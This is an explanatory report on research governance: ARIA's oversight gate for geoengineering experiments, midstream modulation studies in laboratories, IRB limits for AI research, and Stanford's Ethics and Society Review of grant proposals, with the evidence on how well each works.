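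The committee's formal powers mattered less than its timing. It was still deciding how to consult people when the team already had a launch site and a month for the flight, so the most affected group learned about the plans instead of helping to make them. Members of the committee later argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Science) that setting standardised or centralised rules in advance could reduce such tensions.

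### ARIA's version of the gate

Macnaghten and Owen had reached a similar conclusion about SPICE by November 2011. Watson quoted them on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), as saying that the framework should have been in place before the project began, that nobody should have announced a test date before the panel's criteria were met, and that the social research should have received resources earlier.

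The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-sponsored funder, has followed much of this advice. Its £56.8 million Exploring Climate Cooling programme supports 22 teams, five of which plan small outdoor experiments. ARIA set up an independent oversight committee in late 2024, before announcing the projects in spring 2025. The committee's members include Jack Stilgoe, the third of the responsible-innovation researchers, and Shuchi Talati, who founded DSG and served on the SCoPEx committee.

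ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* page describes the steps before an outdoor experiment:

1. The team designs a test whose effects disappear within 24 hours or are fully reversible, and which releases nothing toxic. It identifies the people the test might affect and contacts them.
2. ARIA pays for public engagement before anyone confirms a site. If local support is insufficient, the experiment goes on hold.
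3. The team obtains an independent environmental and legal assessment and shares it with the community, which can ask for changes.
4. The oversight committee examines the plan and recommends approval, revision or refusal.
5. ARIA's chief executive decides, and publishes the committee's letter with a reply. If he rejects its advice, ARIA has to explain why.

ARIA also requires every team to publish its experimental data and let researchers use its patents for free. The patent rule would still have allowed a SPICE scientist to own a patent, but it would have limited what he could do with it.

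The first case to reach the committee was a plan to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it in Nunavut, northern Canada. In its letter of 9 December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval with conditions. It wanted ARIA to make its best effort to obtain consent from two bodies that represent Inuit nationally and internationally, and from the local communities. If they had not consented by the start date, ARIA "could consider postponing".

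Ilan Gur, the chief executive, replied nine days later in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). He approved the funding and ordered an independent legal assessment. He was satisfied that the two local communities had consented. The committee had raised the possibility of waiting for the larger Inuit bodies to consent too, but Gur asked staff only to make their "very best efforts to consult" them before the experiments began and to build consent over time. The experiments were due to start in January, which left little time for consultation.

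This gate changed procedures. For example, the team had to document how it handled dissent and withdrawal of consent. One case isn't enough to tell whether ARIA would stop a test, and the sea-ice project involves a different technique from the one SPICE and SCoPEx studied.

The closest successor to those projects is an ARIA experiment that will send mineral dust to between 15 and 22 km in a box below a weather balloon. The box will open to expose the dust for up to a few weeks, then bring it back to the laboratory, according to SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*. Because it releases nothing, the design avoids what worried people most about SCoPEx, although the scientists may have chosen it only because they need the samples back. In April 2026, the programme's director reported in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) that three of the five outdoor projects,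 including any that might take place in the UK, were still at the first stage of planning.

### Did the work move elsewhere?

Research on solar geoengineering did not shrink after the two cancellations. It received about $340 million worldwide from 2007 to 2025, half of it public, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the UK Parliament. Commercial and philanthropic funders supplied more than $60 million in 2025, over a sixth of the 19-year total. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts this with a few years earlier, when hundreds of researchers signed a call to end public funding for the field.

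Private companies now work outdoors without a gate like EPSRC's or ARIA's. Make Sunsets, an American startup founded in 2022, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits" to the public. The company is tiny, and Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports revenue of $10,328 for November 2026 and enough cash for about 13 months. Make Sunsets has drawn the attention of the US Environmental Protection Agency but continues to operate.

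Stardust, an American-Israeli company founded in 2023, is far larger. It has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and hopes to sell the system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). The sum is roughly the size of ARIA's entire programme. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that the company planned its first outdoor experiments for April 2026. SRM360's tracker entry *Stardust* states that the company has apparently done some kind of outdoor experiment, but lists the place, date and status as undisclosed.

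There is little evidence that this is displacement, although it looks like it. Harvard's decision to end SCoPEx in 2024 can't have created the two companies, because both already existed. Their founders came from startups and Israeli physics, and neither company uses SPICE's hose. Rising temperatures and the growing belief that the world will miss its climate targets explain the new funding at least as well as displacement does.

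The scientists mostly stayed in public research. Watson now leads an ARIA-funded team that is developing drones to fly through volcanic eruptions and study natural particles. Keith moved to the University of Chicago. Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026) reports that he told CNN that Stardust greatly exaggerates its confidence in the safety of its particles. He also said that secret technology and a profit motive conflict with the transparency this research needs.

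A weaker form of displacement remains plausible. Public projects that submit to review move slowly, so companies that do not submit can get ahead of them and may produce the first outdoor results. Testing this would require knowing what Stardust did and when, which the company has not disclosed.

### What the delays cost

Defenders of the experiments think harmless tests were stopped by a controversy about something else. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre called SPICE "a vital first-step" in the research needed before anyone could consider using the technique. Symes argues more broadly that without objective evidence, governments might one day deploy climate cooling without proper public scrutiny.

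The argument is stronger for SCoPEx than for SPICE. SPICE would have shown engineers how a tethered balloon behaves in the wind 1 km up, which is useful but doesn't show what particles do in the stratosphere. SCoPEx would have measured that directly, providing data needed for computer models. But a small release can't show how the whole climate would respond, as the Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert argued in the same CNN coverage.

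Supporters of the gate reply that a physically harmless test can still commit people to a direction. They think the delay was useful because it exposed questions the funders had not answered about ownership, regulation and who speaks for the people affected. Campaigners such as the ETC Group, by contrast, want to stop open-air experiments altogether and would not accept a well-run gate as a solution.

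The record since 2012 partly supports them. ARIA now has rules on patents and consultation that SPICE lacked, and it made them before choosing its projects. But in 2026 POST found that there was still no dedicated, binding international framework for this research. That November, ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledged that there was no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling, or on what terms.

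## Prompting researchers to reflect while they work

A stage gate covers only the decisions that somebody has thought to put before a panel, and most laboratory decisions are too small for that. For example, nobody reviews a doctoral student's decision to use a particular catalyst, skip a repeat measurement or throw leftover material into the ordinary waste.

Some devices are meant to influence these decisions by prompting researchers to think about consequences while they work. The prompt may be a weekly conversation with a social scientist, a professional code of ethics or a piece of software. None of these can block a project or withhold its funding, so any effect depends on the researcher's own judgement.

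### How midstream modulation works

Midstream modulation is the most fully documented of these devices. "Midstream" is the period of laboratory work, after a funder has decided what to support and before anyone sells or regulates the result. "Modulation" means gradually adjusting the course of that work.

Smolka and Fisher explain in *Technology assessment in science and engineering* (2024) that prompting researchers while they work is a response to the Collingridge dilemma. In the laboratory, researchers know something about what they are making and can still change it. But the funder has chosen the topic by then, so the method mostly leaves aside whether anyone should do the research at all.

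Erik Fisher, an American scholar of science policy, developed the method in response to a US law of 2003 that required nanotechnology programmes to integrate research on societal, ethical and environmental concerns. Legislators wanted to avoid what had happened in genetics, where ethicists worked in parallel projects and had little influence on the science. (The EU's "sister projects" in information technology later had the same weakness.)

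In a typical study, a social scientist or humanities scholar, whom Fisher calls an "embedded humanist", joins a laboratory for 12 weeks. The humanist interviews the participating researchers at the start, watches them work, and then meets each of them regularly to discuss a decision they are facing. At the end the humanist repeats the first interview and compares the answers.

The meetings follow a protocol that divides a decision into four parts: the opportunity (what calls for a decision), the relevant considerations, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. Fisher expects researchers to pass through three stages. At first, social factors influence their decisions without their noticing (de facto modulation). They then become aware of those factors (reflexive modulation), and finally they change something because of them (deliberate modulation).

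In the standard version, the humanist asks questions but doesn't promote particular values, so the topics depend on what the researchers choose to discuss. If the engineers building the through-wall breathing sensor never mentioned stalkers, the humanist would not be expected to either. A second version lets the humanist introduce such concerns, but Smolka and Fisher write that few, if any, published studies have included it in their design.

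### One decision at a biotechnology company

Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) describe these conversations in unusual detail in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*. Steven Flipse worked with five researchers at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. The researchers were designing a microbial process to make a substance from renewable resources. At the time, manufacturers made it from petrochemicals. Flipse interviewed each researcher 12 times between October 2009 and February 2010. He and his colleagues added an economic perspective to the protocol because they thought social and technical perspectives alone would not fit a company.

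On 30 October 2009 Flipse discussed a cancelled poster with the project's lead geneticist. The geneticist had wanted to present it at a scientific meeting, and the company's business department had stopped him at the last moment. The conversation fits the four parts of the protocol roughly as follows:

1. **Opportunity.** The geneticist had results and wanted to show them to other scientists.
2. **Considerations.** A presentation could bring him recognition and useful comments, and he thought other scientists ought to know about the work. The business department didn't want to reveal the technology. His abstract would have told the market that DSM was working with yeast. He found the ban hard to square with the company's talk of open innovation.
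3. **Alternatives.** He could wait until the process was further developed, or lobby for permission to attend the next year's conference.
4. **Outcome.** He decided to lobby.

By the final interview, on 22 January 2010, he had permission to speak at a conference. He now argued that DSM needed to convince the market that its process was unique and much greener than a rival process over the product's whole life cycle. Flipse and colleagues count this as deliberate modulation because he had replaced a scientific argument with a social and economic one.

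This is thin evidence of more responsible research. Flipse had meanwhile discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader, so he may have helped get the permission himself. The decision was about publicity, and the account doesn't describe any change to the yeast or the process. The geneticist learned how to persuade his managers, which was useful to him, but it's hard to see who outside the company benefited.

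The before-and-after interviews also provide only limited evidence that the researchers' thinking changed. In October the geneticist could not name any ethical or social issue he had met in his work. In January he mentioned objections to genetic modification and the aim of a greener process. A colleague who had been unsure whether sustainability was one of the project's goals later said that it was. But the project had always aimed to replace a petrochemical product, so these researchers had partly learned to describe its main selling point as a social benefit. A third researcher had already described the project's environmental analysis in his first interview.

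Flipse and colleagues report that four of the five researchers at first saw the meetings as an addition to their work, but all five later saw them as part of it. One said he had regained time elsewhere in the project because he was more focused. Another organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating scientific results, which also covered sustainability. DSM's managers saw the value for individuals but had hoped for a clearer benefit to the whole company.

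### What changed in other laboratories

Fisher had first tried the 12-week method in 2006 with three graduate engineers at the University of Colorado, where he had spent nearly three years in a nanotechnology laboratory. One of the three changed several decisions. Smolka and Fisher describe the clearest case, in which the engineer became aware of contamination and disposal problems with an experimental catalyst and replaced it with a less harmful one.

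The US National Science Foundation then paid for a larger test, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Ten doctoral students would each study two comparable laboratories in different places. Fisher and Guston (2012) reported the findings to the foundation in *STIR*. The programme grew, and Smolka and Fisher count 30 coordinated studies and more than 80 uses of the standard method overall.

In many of the studies, researchers began by denying that they made decisions. "We don't really make decisions around here," a laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist. Later, at the end of a protocol exercise, one of Conley's participants exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" A researcher in another laboratory said there were no politics there, then looked at a diagram he had drawn of his project and began pointing to places where there were.

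The table sorts the reported changes by level of effect.

| Level of effect | Reported changes |
|---|---|
| Wording | Researchers began to describe their work as involving decisions, politics or social aims |
| Procedures and safeguards | Several people in one laboratory went back to wearing lab coats; a researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste; a genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients |
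| Technical design | Fisher's engineer replaced the catalyst; a researcher studying nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent switched from "wet" to "dry" cycle tests |
| Whether the project happens | None in these examples; one laboratory director said it might soon be time to reconsider the research agenda |

The dishwasher case may not belong in an account of ethics. The researcher wanted to know whether the particles stuck to plates, and in the wet tests they hadn't. Fisher and Guston report that the idea of switching to dry tests had come up during a protocol exercise, but the switch looks like ordinary good research.

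The nanomaterials case is stronger because the researcher started out hostile. He called the conversation about disposal "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards he stopped throwing the material in the municipal waste and called a laboratory meeting to ask whether it should go out as hazardous waste, but the group couldn't settle the question. He and Bastien Miorin, the student working with him, concluded that such discussions can at least reveal gaps in policy that people outside a laboratory might never notice. SPICE had met a similar gap, and in both cases careful researchers could not supply the missing rule themselves.

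### Did the conversations cause the changes?

*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) reports a study with a comparison group, which the DSM study lacked. Critics often point out this lack in studies of this kind. Daan Schuurbiers worked with doctoral students in molecular biology at Delft, in the Netherlands, in 2008 and at Tempe, Arizona, in 2009. From each of four research groups, he took one student for the full 12 weeks and one control, whom he interviewed only at the beginning and the end.

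He spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory while following a participant. His questions often began with a technical detail, such as whether a student would repeat a test, and moved on to the supervisor's expectations or time pressure. He also asked broader questions, such as why a student would use a funding proposal to raise expectations that the research might well not fulfil, and what would happen if anybody could order and assemble genes.

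Schuurbiers looked for two kinds of learning and reported finding both. In first-order learning, researchers solve problems within the existing rules and values of their field, for example by following safety procedures more carefully. In second-order learning, which he regarded as more important for social responsibility, they question those rules and values.

His comparison is still weak. With four students on each side, only a very large difference would stand out from ordinary variation between people. The controls also worked in the same groups as the students he was talking to. In one laboratory, the return of the lab coats followed a presentation in which he raised critical questions about safety and started an argument across the whole group. A control who heard about that argument was no longer untreated. It would be better to assign whole laboratories to one condition or the other.

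The outcome measures have problems too. At DSM, Flipse held the conversations, conducted the interviews before and after them, and helped to interpret the results. The participants then checked the interpretation. Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned to give the answers they thought he wanted, or may have enjoyed the attention. They reply that decisions changed as well as answers, citing the geneticist's new argument and the symposium. But both are changes in communication, which a wish to please the interviewer could also produce.

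The laboratories agreed to host the humanists, and a humanist who wants to stay has to remain on good terms with them. Flipse and colleagues write that criticizing researchers more than they can tolerate could damage relations with them and with management. A funder's panel doesn't depend on a team's goodwill in this way. Some of the early STIR investigators were called "spies" and "the politician", so even mild questions could meet with suspicion.

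There is little evidence on whether the changes last. A year and a half after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the laboratory's director told Fisher and Guston that some changes in practice had "stuck" and others had not. He thought a change lasted only if it related to the student's own research motivations. That is one person's impression, but it is plausible, and it suggests that prompting works best when researchers have their own reasons to make the responsible choice.

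### Cheaper prompts: codes and software

A code of ethics costs almost nothing to hand out, unlike twelve weeks of a social scientist's time. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran a controlled experiment on the code published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who responded to 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

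The instruction had no observable effect. An effect should have been easier to produce here than at work, because choosing the ethical answer to an imaginary scenario has no consequences, whereas a real developer might have to delay a product or argue with a manager. But a sample of 168 can miss a small effect, and a single instruction is a much weaker treatment than years of training. Some of the control group may also have already held the code's values.

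The studies measured different things, so they can't show that conversation works and reading doesn't. McNamara and colleagues compared answers between groups, while most of the STIR findings come from investigators describing changes in laboratories where they had worked themselves. If McNamara and colleagues had tested the code in the same way, by asking developers whether they had found it useful, it might have looked successful too.

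Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *"That's important, but..."*, interviewed 20 researchers from different parts of computer science about the unintended consequences of their work. The researchers generally thought it important to consider such consequences but rarely did so, so a lack of concern doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. They had no formal process or strategy for it, and academic life rewarded fast progress and publication. Prompts can help with the lack of a process, and some institutions now provide one, such as Stanford's coaching panel for grant applicants or the impact statements that some conferences require. Prompts do much less about the pressure to publish quickly, because a researcher who stops to redesign a system may still publish later than a rival who doesn't.

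Some of the same researchers then built a tool to make anticipation easier. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) collects reports of technology's undesirable effects from online articles, then summarises and sorts them. In studies with 15 computer scientists, participants could list more consequences, and more varied ones, with the tool than when they relied on their own knowledge or searched online. This is a gain in anticipation, but only in what participants listed, and it is still unclear whether any of them later built something differently.

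More recent work has used human prompting in medicine. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* describes using Fisher's method with scientists studying the disease, through interviews, protocol exercises and observation.

In healthcare AI, *Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes a more assertive approach. Ethicists and social scientists join a project, attend its regular meetings and, where possible, work in the same place as the developers. Unlike the humanist in Fisher's standard version, they do their own ethical analysis and raise problems already known from the literature. An ethicist on the sensor project could bring up the stalker even if no engineer had thought of him. The main benefit the paper reports is greater sensitivity to new concerns, which may not lead a team to change its design.

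### Are small changes enough?

Defenders of midstream modulation can reply that critics ask too much of it, since it was never meant to stop projects. Flipse and colleagues say it is meant to steer research to include broader social aspects without radically changing the research. Fisher and Guston call the changes "proofs of concept" and argue that researchers need to recognise their own part in decisions before they can make better ones. Roop Mahajan, who directed the laboratory in Fisher's first study, has said that the questions often led to innovative solutions and did not slow the technical work.

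This reply is convincing for a decision such as the choice of a catalyst. The engineer had a safer alternative and needed only a reason to look for it. No ethics committee would have met to discuss that catalyst, and a rule written in advance might not have covered it. Thousands of such small improvements could be very valuable if they last.

Prompting researchers to reflect is less convincing when the harm comes from the purpose of the research. In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011), Brian Wynne, who sat on the SPICE panel that year, supports the method but warns that reflection inside laboratories may not alter the direction of innovation unless the institutions around them change too. He contrasts it with British crop science after the fight over genetically modified food, in which protesters destroyed publicly funded field trials. In 2004 a review for the field's main public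 funder called for more attention to public concerns and higher priority for crops that were not genetically modified, and in 2007 the funder began to redirect its money. Wynne argues that this changed which questions researchers asked and which experiments they ran.

He had studied public attitudes to these crops himself and helped interpret them for policymakers, so he was not a detached observer. Still, the comparison is useful because the protesters and the funder affected which research took place, while the STIR conversations mostly affected how researchers did work already under way. Smolka and Fisher acknowledge similar limits. They cite a study of construction research that found the usual technical and economic priorities hard to shift, and another in Mexico where funding, bureaucracy and policy changes made reflection harder.

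A funder could test the modest claim by offering a humanist to willing laboratories and randomly choosing some to receive theirs a year before the others. Someone who didn't know which laboratories had received theirs first could then compare the laboratories' chemical orders, waste records and experimental plans.

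## Ethics review before research money is released

An institutional review board (IRB) can stop an experiment that an embedded humanist could only question, because researchers need the board's approval before they begin work on human subjects. The American system of boards grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated for decades. In 2020 a group at Stanford University adapted the idea to AI. Its panel holds up grant money, rather than experiments, until it has reviewed how the research might affect society.

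### What a review board examines and what it must ignore

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), an institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It checks whether the risks to participants are as small as possible, whether the likely benefits justify those risks, and whether participants have given informed consent.

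If the engineers wanted to test their through-wall breathing sensor on volunteers, a review board would ask whether the volunteers had agreed, whether the radio waves could hurt them and who would see the recordings. It would not ask whether a stalker could use the sensor, because under federal rules, boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

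Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) explain in *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* that this clause is officially meant to keep speculative harms from blocking useful research. They add that it may also protect participants. A board that could count distant benefits to society might use them to excuse harm to the volunteers in the study.

Rothstein and colleagues, who come from 22 countries, compared their national rules for biomedical research. Eight countries require ethics committees to consider the research's implications for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. But ten of the 13 permit it only in the sense that their rules are broad and don't ban it, and in France, for example, committees don't commonly use this permission. In most of the countries, it is generally unknown how often committees consider such questions, how rigorously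 they do so, or whether it has changed any research. Repealing the American prohibition would therefore give committees a power they might seldom use.

### Why most AI research never reaches a board

For AI, the definition of a human subject matters more than the clause on long-range effects. The federal rules cover living people only if the researcher intervenes or interacts with them to get data, or uses private information that could identify them. A team that trains a model on text from public websites usually does neither.

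Even a team that uses identifiable private records can be exempt if those records are publicly available. It can also be exempt if it records the data so that nobody can readily identify the people, and doesn't contact them or try to work out who they are. Engineers could therefore build a hiring algorithm from anonymised job applications without a board examining whether it rejects women.

Boards also tend to interpret the definition of human-subjects research narrowly. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) write in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that boards such as Stanford's don't apply it to a project that studies an algorithm rather than human behaviour. When AI researchers test a system on people, a board protects the people in the test but not those the system will affect later.

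The federal rules apply only to research that the government funds, conducts or regulates, so they usually don't cover a company training a model with its own money. Some companies review such work voluntarily. Since 2013, Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals, but Bernstein and colleagues describe this broader view as rare.

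### Do the boards protect participants?

It is hard to say how well IRBs perform even their original task. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) screened 4,234 titles and abstracts and kept 198 articles on how committees perform. They wrote that, despite this research, there was no consensus on the criteria for judging ethics review.

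Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) point out in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* that audits and accreditation programmes mostly check a committee's structure and procedures. An audit can confirm that a committee has the right members and complete files without showing whether participants are any safer.

Some of the more detailed evidence comes from watching boards at work. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large American medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises their findings. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits. In 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they didn't address ways to reduce that risk.

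These figures describe what members said in reviews, so they may miss judgements members made silently while reading. They still suggest that IRBs put much of their effort into a document. The IRBs also often asked investigators to change a study's design, which some people regard as outside an IRB's job. IRBs can therefore affect how researchers do a study as well as the forms.

Committees' judgements also vary. *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa* (Kass, Hyder and colleagues, 2007) cites an American study that found "serious concerns" with the quality of 14% of reviews, and many other studies in which different committees reached different conclusions. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019) that approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. They want committees to review completed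 research too.

### How Stanford attached a review to its grants

Four Stanford professors designed the Ethics and Society Review (ESR): computer scientist Michael Bernstein, political scientist Margaret Levi, bioethicist David Magnus and philosopher Debra Satz. They wanted it to reach every applicant, because a voluntary service would attract mainly researchers who already cared about ethics. They also wanted the review to happen before a team had settled on its data and methods, much earlier than a conference's review of a finished paper.

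Most AI research at Stanford didn't go through the IRB, but researchers were often looking for money. The four therefore approached the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards grants within the university. HAI agreed to withhold each grant until the team had completed the review. The process has six steps:

1. Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their proposal. They describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce each risk, and explain how they will apply it in their own design.
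2. HAI carries out its ordinary merit review and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal. One knows the general field and another brings a different perspective. Each gives a score from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"), which the applicants don't see, and writes comments, which they do.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult projects. It decides which teams can have their money and which must respond first.
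5. Those teams reply in writing, and the panellists consider the reply. If the two sides aren't converging, they can meet. The team's replies, including any promises, become part of its statement.
6. The panel sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page puts the exchange with researchers at one to two weeks.

For the sensor group, the risk would be a stalker using the device on an occupied flat. The principle might be that rescue sensors shouldn't work in ordinary homes, and the design decision might be an antenna that needs contact with debris. Bernstein and colleagues began requiring principles and design decisions after early applicants named risks and then simply argued that those risks were unlikely.

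The table compares the two kinds of review using the five parts of a device.

| Part | Institutional review board | Ethics and Society Review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research on human subjects under federal rules | An application to a participating grant programme |
| Deliberators | At least five members, one from outside the institution | Stanford faculty and staff from several disciplines |
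| Question | Are the risks to participants justified and as small as possible? | What could go wrong for society, and what will the team do about it? |
| Power | Approve, require changes or reject | Delay the money or advise against funding |
| Point in the work | Before research on participants starts | After HAI has chosen the project, before it pays |

If a team and the panel can't agree, HAI's leadership decides, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants. The statement also says the panel should be "a coach, not a reviewer". Nobody from an affected community sits on the panel, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

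### The AI tutoring project

Six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology worked together on one of the larger grants. They wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel raised three problems.

The first issue was teachers' jobs. The team had written that its tools would help teachers have more impact, and would teach alone only where no human was available. The panel asked which features would make the system more useful as a helper than as a replacement. The researchers cited evidence that teaching was among the jobs least likely to be lost to AI, and promised to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room.

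The panel also asked who would be represented in the data, since a tutor developed with well-off students might serve other students badly. The team put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of this part of the work and promised to test whether the system worked for diverse groups.

The remaining problem was the goal the software would learn to pursue. Suppose an hour of help raises one student's chance of finishing a course from 60% to 80%, and a struggling student's chance from 10% to 15%. A system that earns a reward for each student who finishes will spend the hour on the first student. Students from poorer families tend to drop out more often, so the system could learn to neglect them. The researchers replied that how to prevent this was one of the questions they meant to study, and promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout.

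The panel accepted these answers. The promise about teachers is the clearest change in technical design, although a school could later use the software without a teacher. The testing is a safeguard. In their answer on rewards, the researchers left the design open. That may have been the honest answer that early, but the panel approved the project before anyone knew whether the problem had a solution. Bernstein and colleagues describe the promises but don't report whether the researchers kept them in the finished tutor.

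### What the first year showed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. In the end the panel recommended all 41 for funding.

In 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panellists raised an ethical issue that the applicants had missed, most often harm to particular groups. But they suggested specific ways to reduce a risk for only six projects. Several researchers complained that they needed more help judging how serious a problem was and deciding what to do about it. Bernstein and colleagues admit that panellists tended to behave like academic reviewers.

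To find out whether the process had changed anything, they surveyed the seed-grant researchers. People from 23 of the 35 projects answered, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%.

The published breakdown adds up to 26 answers, of which 15 were positive, including five that were only "somewhat agree". Four of the six people whose teams had to respond to the panel reported an influence, as did 11 of the 20 whose teams didn't. This small difference could easily be due to chance, so writing the statement may have mattered as much as the exchange with the panel. One engineer said the prospect of embarrassment had made his team spend two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology.

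Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change they had made. One had changed the project's main research question, another how the team worked with local experts, and another the approach to privacy and misuse. Six said it was too early to identify changes but expected some. Five saw no effect on their design, and one said that the panel's concerns, though raised before funding, had come too late because the team had already collected its data.

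These results can't show how much the review itself achieved. Bernstein and colleagues had no control group, and they had no baseline because they questioned researchers only afterwards. Some researchers said they had applied to HAI partly because of the review, so self-selection is also a problem. The answers were self-reported, and nobody compared them with project records. Researchers may have found it easier to be candid because the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme.

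If each of the 12 projects that didn't respond had sent one answer reporting no influence, the share would have fallen from 58% to about 39%. The survey also left out the six large projects, where the panel had intervened most. HAI had already selected every project for funding, so the survey can't show whether the new requirement discouraged anyone from applying.

### What teams promised and what they changed

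Two projects that involved sensing people show how much the results varied. In the first, researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure stress at work without attaching anything intrusive to the body. They recognised that oppressive employers or governments might misuse the technology, but wrote only that they would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features.

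In their reply, the researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what they would do about the technology once a company sold it. They then promised to discuss their design's privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. The promise might influence other engineers, but by itself it changes only what the papers say, and an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore that discussion.

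The second project concerned buildings that sense how their occupants feel and adjust in response. Sarah Billington, the civil engineer who led it, describes the review in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021). The panel worried that employers could use the system to watch their workers, a possibility her team hadn't thoroughly considered. The team began exploring new ways to combine and anonymise the data, and expanded its research to ask what information people were willing to share.

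Bernstein and colleagues quote an unnamed engineer, also working on buildings, who said the team might "flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". The two accounts may describe the same project, so they shouldn't count as two successes. They are still stronger evidence than a general statement that the review was useful, because the researchers could say what was different about their plans. Billington's team had already been discussing privacy, which probably made the panel's advice easier to accept.

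### From 41 proposals to more than 160

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, according to a submission by Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. The grants totalled more than $67 million. Bias was the most common concern, raised in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures reflect what applicants and panellists worried about, not what later went wrong.

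The submission describes one case in which the review led to work beyond the original project. Researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. Examples in the instructions for the ESR statement helped them see that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor how people used it.

The panel thought a tool so attractive to malicious users needed stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the panel for help, and the panel started work on a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

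This goes further than the midstream studies, where researchers in a laboratory noticed a gap in the rules on waste but couldn't fill it. Here the researchers had somewhere to take the problem. But the outcome described is a framework, not a redesigned algorithm or a decision against building one.

The review continued after its pilot. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* call required a one-page ESR statement, as does its *2026 Seed Grants* call, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000. The 2026 call also lists the review's recommendations as one of seven selection criteria. It doesn't give the weight of each criterion, but applicants at least know that the review counts, which most applicants to Horizon 2020 could not say about responsible innovation.

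HAI could check more of the promises than it seems to. Grant holders must send a final report within 30 days of the project's end, covering their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call doesn't require them to report on the promises they made to the panel. In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for grant holders to give brief yearly updates, which someone could compare with the original promises.

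### Ethics review at other funders

The EU's Horizon 2020 programme also reviewed ethics after judging scientific merit. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how this worked in its basic-research and training programmes. Every applicant completed a checklist, and those who declared an ethical issue had to write an annex about it. At least two outside experts usually screened each proposal that reached the main funding list. At the European Research Council, staff first decided which proposals needed screening. Serious or complex cases then went to a fuller assessment.

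Stanford requires every applicant to write about risks, including those who believe there are none. A checklist is easier to complete than a written statement and can remind people of problems they had overlooked, but it can also encourage them to tick boxes without much thought. Some Stanford researchers asked for more specific questions, such as whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic, though one of them also worried that a more detailed form could become too much like a template. Stanford compromised by listing common risks, with an example of how to reduce each one, while still asking for a written argument.

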